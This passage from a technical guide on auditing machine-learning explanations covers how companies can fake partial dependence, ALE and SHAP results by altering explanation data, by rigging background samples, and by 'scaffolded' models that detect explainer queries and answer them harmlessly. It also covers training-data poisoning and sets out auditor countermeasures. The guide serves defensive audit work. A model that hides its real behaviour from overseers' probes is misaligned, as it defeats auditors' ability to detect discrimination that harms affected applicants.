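An auditor can use this to estimate how much of the data someone would have to alter to hide an effect. Changing k of n rows puts the altered table at a total variation distance of at most k/n from the original. Flattening a curve with a gap of G between its lowest and highest points requires moving at least one of those points by G/2 or more. A bank that wants to hide a gap of 0.6 must therefore alter at least 30% of the rows, as in the example, while hiding a gap of 0.1 might require altering only 5%.

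Counting changed rows stops being useful if the attacker slightly alters a value in every row, as the gradient and genetic searches tend to do. Then k/n is 1, and the bound rules nothing out. To get a smaller number, the analyst has to group similar values or estimate smooth distributions. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues acknowledge that their numerical estimates of the distance are prone to error.

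The two manipulated sex curves differ by about 0.2 at one point, so by the bound the two altered datasets must be at least 0.2 apart in total variation, and at least one of them must be 0.1 or more from the original. If the Jensen-Shannon distance between whole datasets were 0.026, the total variation distance could be at most about 0.04. The joint distribution of the features must therefore have changed more than the small column averages of the Jensen-Shannon distance suggest.

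### Whether another kind of plot is safer

The most common alternative to a PDP is a plot of accumulated local effects (ALE). To plot age, the analyst takes only the applicants whose real age is in a narrow interval, say 30 to 31, and measures how the model's output changes when she changes their age from one end of the interval to the other. She averages those changes and repeats this for every interval. The plot's value at age v is the sum of the averages from the youngest age up to v. This method avoids most unrealistic inputs because each applicant's age changes only slightly.

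Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues derive a bound for ALE as well:

|ALE(v) − ALE\*(v)| ≤ 2L · (v − v₀) · D

Here L is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change, and v₀ is the value where the curve starts. D is also a total variation distance, but it compares only original and altered rows with the same value of the plotted feature, and it uses the value at which they differ most. The bound grows from left to right because errors accumulate along the curve. The theorem gives no finite bound for a decision tree or any other model whose output jumps, because such a model has no finite L.

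D is a more serious weakness in practice because an attacker can succeed by altering only a few rows. With the same-sign model, suppose 50 of 1,000 rows have an x₁ in the narrow interval around zero. If x₂ is positive in 40 of those 50 and negative in the other 10, the ALE curve rises by (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6 at zero, as the PDP does. Changing x₂ from positive to negative in 15 of the 50 rows removes this rise. Flattening the PDP on the same data would require altering 300 rows.

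The experiments in the same paper point the same way, although they compared PDPs with conditional dependence and did not poison data behind ALE plots. A conditional dependence plot shows the model's average output among rows whose real value is close to v, so it too relies on a subset of rows at each point. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues used neural networks trained on three datasets:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of logistic regression |
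|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima (diabetes) | 768 | 9 | 77% | 66% |
| HELOC (credit repayment) | 9,871 | 23 | 74% | 72% |
| Synthetic | 5,000 | 20 | 92% | 83% |

In each dataset they chose the least important feature, a middling one and the most important one, and looked at the curve's height at three values of each. They ran a genetic search with 100 copies of the data for 200 rounds to try to push each height towards 0 or 1. The search altered only the two most important columns other than the plotted feature. They repeated every search five times and compared the results with the effect of random noise.

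On the Pima data, the search could change the explanation drastically in most cases. On the synthetic data it often had little effect, although the network there was the most accurate of the three. Across the experiments, partial dependence was on average more robust than conditional dependence. The test made the attack easier in one respect, because the search handled each height of the curve separately and didn't have to find a single altered dataset that changed the whole curve.

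ALE also did badly on a different test. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues added random noise to the weights of networks trained on six datasets, and the ALE curves changed significantly less than the PDPs. They count this against ALE because an explanation should change when the model's weights are randomized. An auditor who suspects the data therefore gains little by asking for an ALE plot instead of a PDP.

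### Poisoned training data

The attacks described so far leave the model unchanged. An attacker who poisons the training data changes the model itself. The harder part is changing its explanation while keeping its accuracy about the same, so that nobody investigates. There is little evidence on how well this works for global explanations.

The closest result is for linear regression, where each feature's coefficient is also the slope of its PDP, so the coefficients already serve as a global explanation. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (2020) considers an attacker who can see the whole dataset and adds one row of limited size, chosen to change one coefficient while disturbing the others as little as possible. This can make a feature look more or less important to anyone who interprets the model. The result does not show whether the method carries over to more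 complex models, such as a forest of a thousand trees.

For complex models, the better evidence is about explanations of single cases. Zhang, Gao and Su (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, added examples to a neural network's training data that closely surrounded a chosen test case in the network's internal representation. This let them change the case's saliency map, which shows which parts of the input mattered to the prediction, while trying to preserve the network's classification performance. The attack targets particular cases and requires knowing the network's design and parameters, so the experiments do not establish that an attacker could manipulate an average over thousands of cases.

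*Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (2025) compared average SHAP effects over 100 samples as the share of poisoned training data increased, in a model of simulated agents playing a game. The agents' contributions shifted, but the model's performance also fell, to 63% when 40% of the data was poisoned, so ordinary monitoring would have detected a problem. With 20% poisoned, the difference from the clean model was not statistically significant (p = 0.26), even though the paper recommends SHAP for detecting such attacks.

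Two other papers seem relevant but describe different kinds of attack. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes an attack on PDPs as poisoning the training data. This appears to be the attack by Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek. If so, the description is mistaken, because that attack alters the explanation data after training. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) considers organisations that train a model together without pooling their data. A malicious participant distorts the shared global explanation by submitting false summaries, such as ones that always exaggerate the same group of features, while keeping its own error within normal limits. It does not need to poison any training rows.

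In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2024) propose a method for finding the training rows that most influence a local or global explanation. Their case studies concern the cost of recourse, meaning how much rejected people would have to change to get a favourable decision, both on average and as a difference between protected groups. Inspecting the rows the method finds and retraining the model without them could help a reviewer trace a suspicious explanation to its source. She would need the training data, and their implementation requires a model trained by gradient descent.

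None of these works shows that poisoning a complex model's training rows can change its PDP without reducing its accuracy. An auditor who has only a supplied plot and supplied rows should worry about the explanation data first.

### The checks, in order

The auditor should start with the ICE curves, because they take almost no extra work to produce. Whoever drew the PDP has already computed the model's output for every row at every plotted value and only has to show the results before averaging. In the same-sign example, ten curves that each jump by 1 refute the claim that the model ignores x₁. The curves do not prove that anyone altered the data, since effects can cancel out in the same way across real rows.

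Flat ICE curves are weaker evidence, because an attacker may be able to move the rows to a region where the model ignores the plotted feature. In Friedman's formula, setting every x₂ to 0 flattens each ICE curve for x₁ along with the average. If a bank's model used sex only for applicants without savings, the bank could hide this by supplying only applicants with savings. The auditor therefore has to check whether the rows resemble the people the model scores.

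To answer that, she needs data that the audited party has not handled, such as application records she obtained directly or an earlier dataset that a regulator holds. She should compare whole rows, not just individual columns. Suppose a model outputs 1 when the product of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is positive, and 0 otherwise. The true data has eight rows, with x₂ and x₃ both positive in four and both negative in the other four, so the PDP for x₁ rises from 0 to 1. The attacker takes two rows of each type and swaps x₃ values between the types. Each column still contains the same numbers, so any column-by-column comparison gives a distance of zero. But x₂ and x₃ now have the same sign in only half the rows, so the PDP is flat at 0.5.

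A practical way to compare whole rows is to mix equal numbers of supplied and independent rows and train a classifier to tell them apart. If it does better than chance on rows it has not seen, the two sets differ. The best accuracy any classifier can achieve is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so 65% accuracy implies a distance of at least about 0.3, apart from sampling error. The comparison should include the plotted column because the attack leaves that column untouched while altering the others, so a changed relationship between, say, age and blood pressure may be the clearest sign of manipulation.

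This check can miss manipulated data, and it can flag data that nobody manipulated. Hiding a gap of 0.1 may require a total variation distance of only 0.05, in which case even the best possible classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time. She would need roughly 2,500 test rows to have a good chance of distinguishing that accuracy from guessing. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek also suggest that a future attack could penalise large changes to the data, which would leave less evidence. A real difference may also be innocent, for example if the two sets of rows come from different years.

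If she can query the model, she can recompute the PDP on her own rows and doesn't need to work out who altered what. With 1,000 randomly drawn applicants and outputs between 0 and 1, each point on her curve has a 95% margin of error of at most about 0.03. If the supplied curve is at 0.5 where hers is at 0.8, the bound above implies that the supplied data differ from the real population by about 0.3 or more in total variation, after allowing for sampling error in both curves. If the audited party runs the queries for her, she also has to establish which model produced the answers.

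The last check is to run the robustness search herself, starting from the best rows she has and allowing only changes she considers plausible. This is most useful when she can't get a good independent sample and wants to know whether modest differences in the data could reverse the conclusion, but it doesn't detect tampering. She should run the search several times, because the result depends heavily on the random start. For the support vector machine on the Friedman data, the score averaged 576 over six runs, with a standard deviation of 580, and for neural networks the searches tended to end at two opposite curves. If the curve still rises after every run, she has some reason to believe the rise, though a better search might still flatten it. If some runs produce a rising curve and others a falling one, she should not rely on the PDP for that feature. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek advise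 against using PDPs to explain very complex models.

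## Checking the background sample behind a SHAP explanation

A company can shrink a feature's SHAP score without changing any values in the data, whereas an attacker has to change values in the explanation data to manipulate a partial dependence plot. SHAP's background set is usually a small sample that somebody chooses from a much larger table. Laberge and colleagues worked out how a company could choose this sample so that a sensitive feature nearly disappears from the chart, even though every row it hands over describes a real person.

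### All of the outputs, few of the rows

In their scenario, an auditor suspects that a company's model disadvantages one group, say women. She asks for the model's score for everyone in the company's data, along with each person's sex. The company agrees, because the list reveals nothing else about these people or about how the model works. The list shows that women get lower scores on average.

The company replies that the gap may come from legitimate features rather than sex. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with two invented models. Both classify everyone correctly and give the two groups unequal outcomes. The global SHAP score of the sensitive feature is −1 for one model and 0 for the other, which relies on a correlated feature instead.

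To find out which kind of model she has, the auditor wants to compute SHAP scores with the women as the explained cases and the men as the background set, so that the scores add up to the gap. She needs complete rows and permission to query the model on artificial inputs. The company allows the queries but objects to handing over everyone's records. Because SHAP users normally work with samples, they agree that the company will supply a few hundred complete rows, supposedly drawn at random. The auditor can compare the outputs for those rows with the full list she already has.

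### Why choosing the rows is enough

Let φⱼ be the sensitive feature's average score over the explained cases when row j is the only background row. The global score is a weighted average of these row scores:

Φ = ω₁φ₁ + ω₂φ₂ + … + ω_Nφ_N

The weights ω are never negative and add up to 1. In an honest random sample, each of the N rows is equally likely to be selected, so each weight is 1/N on average. A company that wants a smaller score can favour rows whose φⱼ is close to zero or has the opposite sign. It can compute every φⱼ in advance because it has the model and all the rows.

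An invented model with two features shows the effect. Feature s is 1 for men and 0 for women, and feature u is 1 for people who work part-time and 0 for those who work full-time. The model outputs 0.6 for every man, 0.5 for a full-time woman and 0.1 for a part-time woman. Half of the men work part-time. The case being explained is a full-time woman, (s, u) = (0, 0).

| Background row (s, u) | Its output | Change from s if s switches first | Change from s if u switches first | Score for s | Score for u |
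|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time man (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.1: −0.5 | 0.6 to 0.5: −0.1 | **−0.30** | +0.20 |
| Full-time man (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.5: −0.1 | 0.6 to 0.5: −0.1 | **−0.10** | 0 |

With equal numbers of part-time and full-time men in the background, the score for sex is −0.20 and the score for part-time work is +0.10. If the company supplies one part-time man for every nine full-time men, the scores become −0.12 and +0.02. Both pairs add up to −0.10, the difference between the woman's output and the men's. All the men in both samples have an output of 0.6, so the auditor can't tell the samples apart by comparing outputs, but can by counting part-time workers. A fair sample of 200 men would have about 100 part-time workers, while the company's would have about 20.

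As an honest-looking shortcut, the company could have drawn many random samples and submitted the one with the smallest score. Laberge and colleagues call this the brute-force method. It works badly because the scores of random samples cluster around the true score. In the example, the best of 1,000 random samples of 200 men would typically give about −0.18.

There is also a limit on what selection can do, similar to the one for partial dependence plots. If the chosen weights are at a total variation distance TV from equal weights, then

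|change in Φ| ≤ TV · (largest φⱼ − smallest φⱼ)

Going from equal shares to 10:90 is a total variation distance of 0.4, and the row scores are 0.2 apart, so the score could move by at most 0.08, which is exactly how far it moved. A large reduction therefore requires either a large change in the mix of rows or row scores that vary widely. The selected score must also stay within the range of the row scores, so no selection of men would bring the score for sex closer to zero than −0.10.

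### Keeping the outputs in place

In most real data, favouring some rows also changes the distribution of outputs, which the auditor can see. Laberge and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least work needed to turn the original distribution into the new one, where work is the amount of weight moved times the distance it moves. If half of the weight is on outputs of 0.2 and half on outputs of 0.8, changing the split to 60:40 means moving 0.1 of the weight a distance of 0.6, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.06.

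The company looks for the weights that minimize

β · (ω₁φ₁ + … + ω_Nφ_N) + λ · W(ω)

Here β is 1 if the honest score is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the first term falls as the honest score shrinks. W(ω) is the Wasserstein distance between the weighted outputs and the original ones, and λ sets how much the company cares about keeping them close. The whole task is a linear program, because the score is linear in the weights and the Wasserstein distance is the solution of a linear problem. Laberge and colleagues rewrite it as a minimum-cost network flow problem, which efficient algorithms can solve.

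In the two-feature example, the model outputs 0.6 for both part-time and full-time men, so W is 0 when full-time men replace part-time men. The penalty therefore has no effect for any λ, and the algorithm would put all the weight on full-time men.

For real data, the company has to choose λ. It tries a range of values and, for each, draws 100 samples with the resulting weights and runs the auditor's tests on them. It keeps the weights that give the smallest score among those whose samples the tests flag less than 10% of the time. Then it draws one sample with these weights and sends it to the auditor. This procedure assumes that the company knows which tests the auditor will use.

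### How much the score fell

Laberge and colleagues tried this on four public datasets. The models predicted reoffending within two years (COMPAS, records of offenders in Florida), an income above $50,000 (Adult, from the 1994 US census), whether a customer of a Portuguese bank would take out a term deposit (Marketing), and whether a community's rate of violent crime was below the median (Communities). They ran 46 attacks on neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model, using samples of 200 rows.

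| Dataset | Rows | Sensitive feature | Gap in average output between groups | Median reduction in the feature's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Race | 0.11 to 0.12 | About 90% |
| Adult | 48,842 | Gender | 0.19 to 0.20 | About 50% |
| Marketing | 41,175 | Aged 30 to 60 or not | 0.10 to 0.11 | About 90% |
| Communities | 1,994 | At least 90% white or not | 0.50 to 0.54 | About 50% |

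Even on Adult and Communities, the most successful attack cut the score by about 90%. The attack left the gaps between the groups in place but attributed them to other features, which is what the company needs for its defence. In one attack on the Adult data, gender's score went from the most negative to the sixth most negative.

The method has two limits that help an auditor. It applies only to the version of SHAP that substitutes background values directly, although that is the usual version, and it was designed to hide a single feature, when several features often carry the same information. In the Adult data, for example, relationship and marital status can both reveal a person's gender. When Laberge and colleagues extended the method to shrink the scores of all three features together, their preliminary results showed large reductions for two of them, while the third stayed about the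 same or became slightly more negative. An auditor should therefore add up the scores of the sensitive feature and its close proxies before concluding that their combined share is small.

### Why the tests on outputs failed

The auditor in these experiments used two tests. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples by plotting, for each, the share of outputs at or below every possible value. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The auditor draws her own random sample from the full list of outputs and compares it with the company's. The Wald test compares averages. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the full list, and m is the mean output of the M supplied rows, it computes

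(m − μ) / (σ/√M)

In a fair sample this number is usually between −2 and 2. The auditor runs both tests on both groups, for four tests in total. To keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5% or below, she raises the alarm only if at least one of the four results would occur less than 1.25% of the time in a fair sample.

Laberge and colleagues checked this calibration by running the procedure 1,000 times on truly random samples. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% to 5.0% of the runs, depending on the dataset and model. So the tests worked as designed but still consistently failed to detect the attack.

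Calibration shows that a test rarely flags an honest company, but not how often it detects a dishonest one. With 200 outputs on each side, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises an alarm at this threshold only if the curves are at least about 0.16 apart at some point. Since the auditor holds the full list, it is worth comparing the supplied outputs with all of it rather than with a sample. This would reduce the required gap to about 0.11 at no extra cost.

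A more sensitive test on outputs would still miss the manipulation in the two-feature example, where the outputs for the background rows don't change. The auditor tests only those outputs, but SHAP scores depend on the model's outputs for combinations of the explained case and a background row, such as a part-time woman. Two men with the same output can produce quite different combinations when used as background rows.

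### Two neighbouring methods

The idea of hiding a feature by changing the background is slightly older. Baniecki and Biecek (2022) introduced a method that alters the background data itself in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, and tested it on healthcare and finance tasks. The method works like the genetic search for partial dependence plots, but favours the copies of the background set that give the smallest score. They also recommend it to honest users who want to check how stable an explanation is.

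When Laberge and colleagues ran such a search against their detector, the detector often caught it. The tests soon flagged the altered data on Marketing and Communities, the datasets with the most features. They flagged it less often on Adult, but even after two and a half hours of searching, the largest reductions were only about 15%. Because the search doesn't account for how features go together, it can produce implausible people, for whom the model's outputs are unpredictable. This comparison comes from the inventors of the rival method, and the genetic search had no penalty for departing from the original data. It shows that altering data without such a penalty leaves traces, but a search with a suitable penalty might leave fewer.

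Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara introduced the selection technique in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019), where they used it to fake the fairness figure itself. In their scenario, a company publishes a sample of its decisions as proof that it treats two groups equally. The company first sets the number of approvals and refusals to include from each group so that the approval rates match. It then picks the individual rows that keep the sample as close as possible to the original data in Wasserstein distance.

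One of the lenders simulated by Fukuchi and colleagues approves applicants whose income, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.5, but gives one group a bonus of 0.2. Incomes are spread evenly, so the approval rates are 50% and 70%. The researchers selected 200 of 1,000 applicants so that the approval rate was about 60% in both groups. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests comparing incomes in the selection with those in an independent sample rejected the selection about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest sample. At the same setting on COMPAS, selected samples of 2,000 records were about as close to independent records as random samples were.

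This trick would fail against the auditor in the SHAP scenario, because she has everybody's output and can compute the gap herself. The company in that scenario accepts the gap but disputes its cause. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) presents a later, different method that uses shuffling attacks with adjustable frequency to change both a model's apparent fairness and its SHAP scores.

### Scores that change without any cheating

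An auditor who gets a different score from the company's has not necessarily caught a fraud. Sampling alone produces differences, especially when the software uses only 100 background rows. If she draws M explained cases and M background rows at random, the 95% margin of error for a global score is about

1.96 · √[(σ_F² + σ_B²)/M]

where σ_F is the standard deviation of the score across explained cases, and σ_B is its standard deviation across background rows. Laberge and colleagues cite the theorem from which this follows, but the interval printed in their appendix is only half as wide, apparently by mistake. In the two-feature example there is one fixed explained case, so σ_F is 0, σ_B is 0.1, and 200 random men give −0.20 with a margin of about 0.014.

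The margin is valid only for a random sample. On the rigged sample, in which one man in ten works part-time, the formula gives −0.12 with a margin of about 0.008. A company could present this interval as evidence of precision, even though the true score lies far outside it.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations of single predictions vary in ordinary use. They kept each model fixed and explained the same cases five times, with a new background set of 100 rows each time. For a neural network trained on part of a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two small datasets, on German credit and diabetes, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96% to 97% of runs. Some of this variation may come from another source of randomness in the SHAP software, which their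 setup did not fully control.

The scores changed little in these experiments, but several features had similar scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them. A fall in gender's rank from first to sixth is therefore weaker evidence of manipulation than a 90% fall in its score. Averaging explanations over many people makes a global score steadier, but it does not remove the error from the background sample, because every explanation uses the same background rows.

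Some analysts get more repeatable results by replacing the background with a few representative averages, found by k-means clustering. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. On the borrower data, however, the top three features usually differed from those computed with the full background by more than the study's benchmark for random disagreement. For a decision tree, this happened in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random samples. The compressed background describes a different population, so the explanations are stable but relative to that population instead of the original one.

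A simpler check is to increase the sample size until the scores stop changing much. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement-like material made from slag, tried 50, 100, 150 and 200 background rows over ten random splits of the data, and used 200 because the results for 150 and 200 hardly differed. This check addresses sampling error but can't rule out biased selection, because if the rows are drawn with rigged weights, the scores will settle at the manipulated values as the sample grows.

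The choice of reference group also affects the scores, however large the sample is. Suppose the company in the two-feature example uses all applicants as the background instead of men, and half of the applicants are women, half of whom work part-time. The female rows have the same sex as the explained woman, so they contribute 0 to the score for sex, which shrinks from −0.20 to −0.10. The company hasn't hand-picked any rows, and comparing her with all applicants is an ordinary use of SHAP. But the scores now add up to the difference between this woman and the average applicant, so they no longer divide the gap between her and the men. To explain the gap between the groups, an auditor has to insist on the other group as the reference.

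*RelShap* (2026) allows only background rows and feature combinations that respect the relationships in the data. This rule may avoid absurd comparisons, but it is another choice that affects the score, so the auditor should commit to it before anyone sees the results.

### How the features are encoded

Even with the same people in the background sample, the score can depend on how the company records their features. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied models that predict income and public health insurance from US census survey data for Virginia. For one person, age had a SHAP score of 0.99 and ranked first. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 intervals and replaced each age with the median of its interval, the score fell to 0.37 and the rank to fifth, although the model and the SHAP software were the same.

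Another set of experiments retrained the model for each encoding, and the rank of age changed by up to 20 places for some people. This is less surprising, because a model given only coarse age groups may actually use age less. The experiments that matter for an audit are those with a fixed model, because the explanation changes while the deployed model stays the same.

Hwang and colleagues had a search program choose the boundaries of the age groups so that age would look as unimportant as possible. To limit the damage, they used a measure they call fidelity, the share of people for whom the SHAP scores still add up to the model's original decision. On the income data, fidelity was 88.6% with two age groups and 94.6% with seven. The company had an easier option for race. On the insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and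 fidelity was still 98%.

Grouping ages or merging small categories is routine data preparation, so a company can justify it more easily than a biased sample. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover these decisions but offer no technical defence. An auditor can at least ask for the original values and the exact steps that turn them into the model's inputs. She can then run the real records through those steps and compare the results with the recorded decisions. If one in ten doesn't match, the explanation concerns altered inputs. The merged race categories show that a good match is not enough, so she should also recompute the scores with the encoding the deployed model uses.

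### Draw the sample, test the rows, report a range

The most effective change to the audit is to have the auditor choose the rows. She already has a list with an output for every person, so she can number the entries, pick 200 from each group at random and ask for the complete records of those people. The company discloses no more records than before, which answers its objection about privacy. She should also fix the random seed and turn off any automatic reduction to 100 rows, so that another analyst can reproduce the result.

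She then has to check that she received the records she asked for. Querying the model on each one and comparing its output with the list will expose careless substitutions. It wouldn't expose a company that replaced a part-time man with a full-time one, since the model outputs 0.6 for both. To catch that, she needs to trace at least some rows to a source the company can't edit, such as applications she obtained from the applicants. Even a fair background sample doesn't protect against a scaffolded model, which gives harmless outputs for the artificial inputs SHAP creates.

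If the company insists on choosing the sample, she should test the inputs as well as the outputs. She should first compare simple counts within each group, such as how many of the men work part-time, then compare combinations of features and run the previous section's classifier test on whole rows. For these comparisons she needs reliable figures for the full population, which the list of outputs does not contain.

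These tests can miss manipulation. Fukuchi and colleagues let their simulated detector know in advance that income was the feature to test, because tests on many features together had very little power in preliminary trials. For the same reason, they did not use such tests on COMPAS or Adult. The attack by Laberge and colleagues penalizes only changes in outputs, so it may leave visible traces in the inputs, but a company could add a penalty for those too. A random sample drawn by the auditor is therefore better evidence than a sample that passes these tests.

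She can also look at the row scores φⱼ before they are averaged. The standard SHAP software does not report them, and Laberge and colleagues had to modify it to get them, but running it with one background row at a time gives the same numbers. If some row scores are strongly negative and others strongly positive, a global score near zero may just result from cancellation, and it will depend heavily on which rows are in the sample. If they are all negative, no selection from those rows can bring the score to zero.

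Finally, a SHAP explanation should give each feature a range or distribution of scores instead of a single score. Hwang and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating the calculation and reporting the distribution of results. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, propose an interval that contains every score a feature could get under a set of plausible populations. In one of their examples, a classifier with three yes-or-no features, x, y and z, accepts anyone with at most one yes, and the person whose result is being explained has none. If half of the population has x, half has y and three quarters have z, then z gets the highest score, 0.25, and x and y get 0.19 each. If only a quarter have z, its score falls to 0.08, the lowest of the three, and x and y get 0.15 each.

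Cifuentes and colleagues prove that computing such intervals exactly is NP-complete even for decision trees whose features are yes-or-no and independent of one another, so no known method is fast in every case. In experiments on real data, they found that most rankings could change within the range of plausible populations, even among the top three features. An auditor who has a collection of complete rows and only wants to know how selecting from them could change the global score has an easier task. She can sort the row scores, shift a chosen share of the weight from one end to the other and see how far the global score moves.

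She can compute the score for several random samples from the proper reference group, then for any other reference group the company considers reasonable, and report the results separately. In the two-feature example, the score for sex is −0.20 ± 0.014 against randomly drawn men and −0.10 against all applicants, while hand-picked men could give anything from −0.30 to −0.10. None of these scores is zero, so every background shows that the model uses sex, but the company and its critics can justify different figures for how much it does.

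## Checking whether the model answers artificial queries differently from real cases

An auditor who draws every row herself and traces each one to a genuine application can still get a false explanation, because the company may have tampered with the model instead of the data. PDP, SHAP and LIME query the model with artificial rows. If the company can distinguish these rows from real applications, it can build a model that makes its usual decisions for applicants but returns harmless answers for the artificial rows.

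### Where the artificial rows come from

Huang and Hooker point out in *When AI Transparency Backfires* that, in car insurance, a PDP for age produces pairings such as a young driver with decades of driving history. With 14 features, SHAP can mix the explained case with a background row in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways, and only the two original rows are certain to be real. The usual form of LIME for tables adds random noise to the numbers in a row, so it may query the model on someone aged 41.3 with 2.4 previous convictions.

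Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, made LIME-style perturbed copies of the COMPAS records and reduced both sets to two dimensions. Even after this simplification, the copies were spread out very differently from the real records. The researchers concluded that telling the two apart is not hard.

Artificial rows stand out when the overwritten feature is closely linked to another, as a driver's age is to the number of years since the driving test. If the feature is unrelated to all the others, overwriting it produces a row that could well describe a real person.

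### Two models that agree on every real case

An extreme example shows how much the explanation depends on these rows. Let s be an applicant's sex, with 0 for women and 1 for men, and let z be the type of job, with 0 for office work and 1 for warehouse work. Suppose a town has equal numbers of women and men, and every woman works in an office and every man in a warehouse. Model A approves anyone with s = 1, and Model B approves anyone with z = 1.

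| s | z | Share of real applicants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The two models give the same output for every real applicant. To get the PDP for s, the analyst sets s to 0 in every row and averages the outputs for (0,0) and (0,1), then sets s to 1 and averages the outputs for (1,0) and (1,1). Model A's curve goes from 0 to 1, the largest effect possible, while model B's stays at 0.5. The curves differ only because the models give different outputs for the two combinations that no real applicant has.

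SHAP gives the same split. If the explained case is a man and the baseline is a woman, SHAP attributes model A's entire score of +1 to sex and model B's to the job.

With less extreme decisions, the curve can change direction. Suppose every real woman scores 0.4 and every real man 0.6. If the model outputs 0 for (0,1) and 1 for (1,0), the curve rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If it instead outputs 1 for (0,1) and 0 for (1,0), the curve falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

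The example shows that a model's decisions about real people don't determine its PDP, which leaves the company free to choose part of the explanation. It doesn't show an unfair model passing for a fair one, because Models A and B treat all real people identically. Replacing one with the other would make no difference to any woman in the town unless she took a warehouse job. To hide discrimination that a fairer model would have avoided, the company needs real data in which some women and men have the same job, and a way to recognise the artificial rows without such a clean rule.

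### Building a scaffold

Slack and colleagues start from a biased model f that the company wants to use, and a harmless rule ψ that ignores the sensitive feature. The scaffolded model e combines them:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case

e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

The company needs a component, the recogniser, to decide which line applies. To build it, the company copies rows from a table of real cases, alters the copies as the explainer would, labels each row as real or altered, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. To imitate LIME, Slack and colleagues added random noise to each value. To imitate SHAP, they replaced a random subset of each row's values with background values. Their recogniser was a standard random forest of 100 trees. The company needs to know what sort of rows the explainer submits, but not how it weights the answers.

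They tested the method on COMPAS, Communities and Crime, and German Credit. On each dataset, f used only the sensitive feature, which made it as biased as possible. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, they added one or two columns unrelated to race, and ψ used only those. For German Credit, ψ used an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. They built everything on 90% of the rows and tested it on the remaining 10%.

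| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 6,172 | 1,994 | 1,000 |
| Sensitive feature | Race | White share of population | Gender |
| LIME: cases in which it lost first place | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP: the same, ψ using one feature | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP: the same, ψ using two features | 67% | 71% | – |
| Agreement of e with f, version built for LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
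| Agreement of e with f, version built for SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The attack worked almost perfectly against LIME. In one COMPAS explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0 and the weight on the unrelated column went from 0 to 0.42, even though the real decisions did not change.

SHAP was harder to fool. Race still ranked first in the explanations for 16% of the COMPAS cases, or 33% when ψ used two features, so an auditor who collected a few hundred explanations would notice. These results fall short of the claim in Slack and colleagues' introduction that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important for any test case. With two features, ψ returned yes when exactly one of them was 1, so neither feature was informative alone. Slack and colleagues attribute the weaker result to SHAP's sum rule, which tends to spread the credit over several features when no single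 one stands out.

The attack on SHAP also changed decisions about real cases. On Communities and Crime, the scaffolded model's decisions differed from the biased model's for about a quarter of the held-out communities, because the recogniser mistook some real rows for artificial ones. A company trying to keep its discriminatory decisions would have lost many of them. The German Credit figures come from only about 100 people, so a rate of 85% has a margin of error of around 7 percentage points.

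### How good the recogniser has to be

Slack and colleagues varied the recogniser's quality on COMPAS and measured it with the F1 score. This score is a kind of average of the share of flagged rows that are artificial and the share of artificial rows that the recogniser flags. A perfect recogniser scores 1.

LIME kept ranking race first until the recogniser's F1 score reached about 0.8, then quickly stopped doing so. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but the change was gradual, and race dropped out of first place entirely only when the recogniser was very accurate. When the recogniser could not tell artificial rows from real ones, both explainers correctly identified race. The attack therefore depends on how easily the artificial rows can be distinguished from real ones, which an auditor can investigate herself.

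Changing the explainer's settings gave little protection. The attack on LIME worked equally well across a wide range of neighbourhood widths and with a different distance measure. The attack on SHAP was designed for a background of 10 cluster averages, but it worked just as well when the auditor used 5 or 15. A background of all zeros made it stronger.

Changing the explainer itself helped more. Scaffolds built for LIME failed against SHAP, while those built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor should therefore run both, without announcing beforehand which explainers she will use. A company could eventually defeat this defence by training its recogniser on altered rows from both explainers, though Slack and colleagues did not test such a model.

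### What happens to the global SHAP chart

These experiments rank features for single cases. We can use the sum rule to work out what a global chart would look like in a simple example.

Suppose a biased model with ten features outputs 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, and the recogniser detects every mixture of two people. The harmless rule ψ copies a yes-or-no feature u that is 1 for half the men and half the women, independently of everything else. The auditor explains the men against a background of women, so the scores must add up to 1, the gap between the model's outputs for the two groups. For the original model, sex gets the full score of 1.

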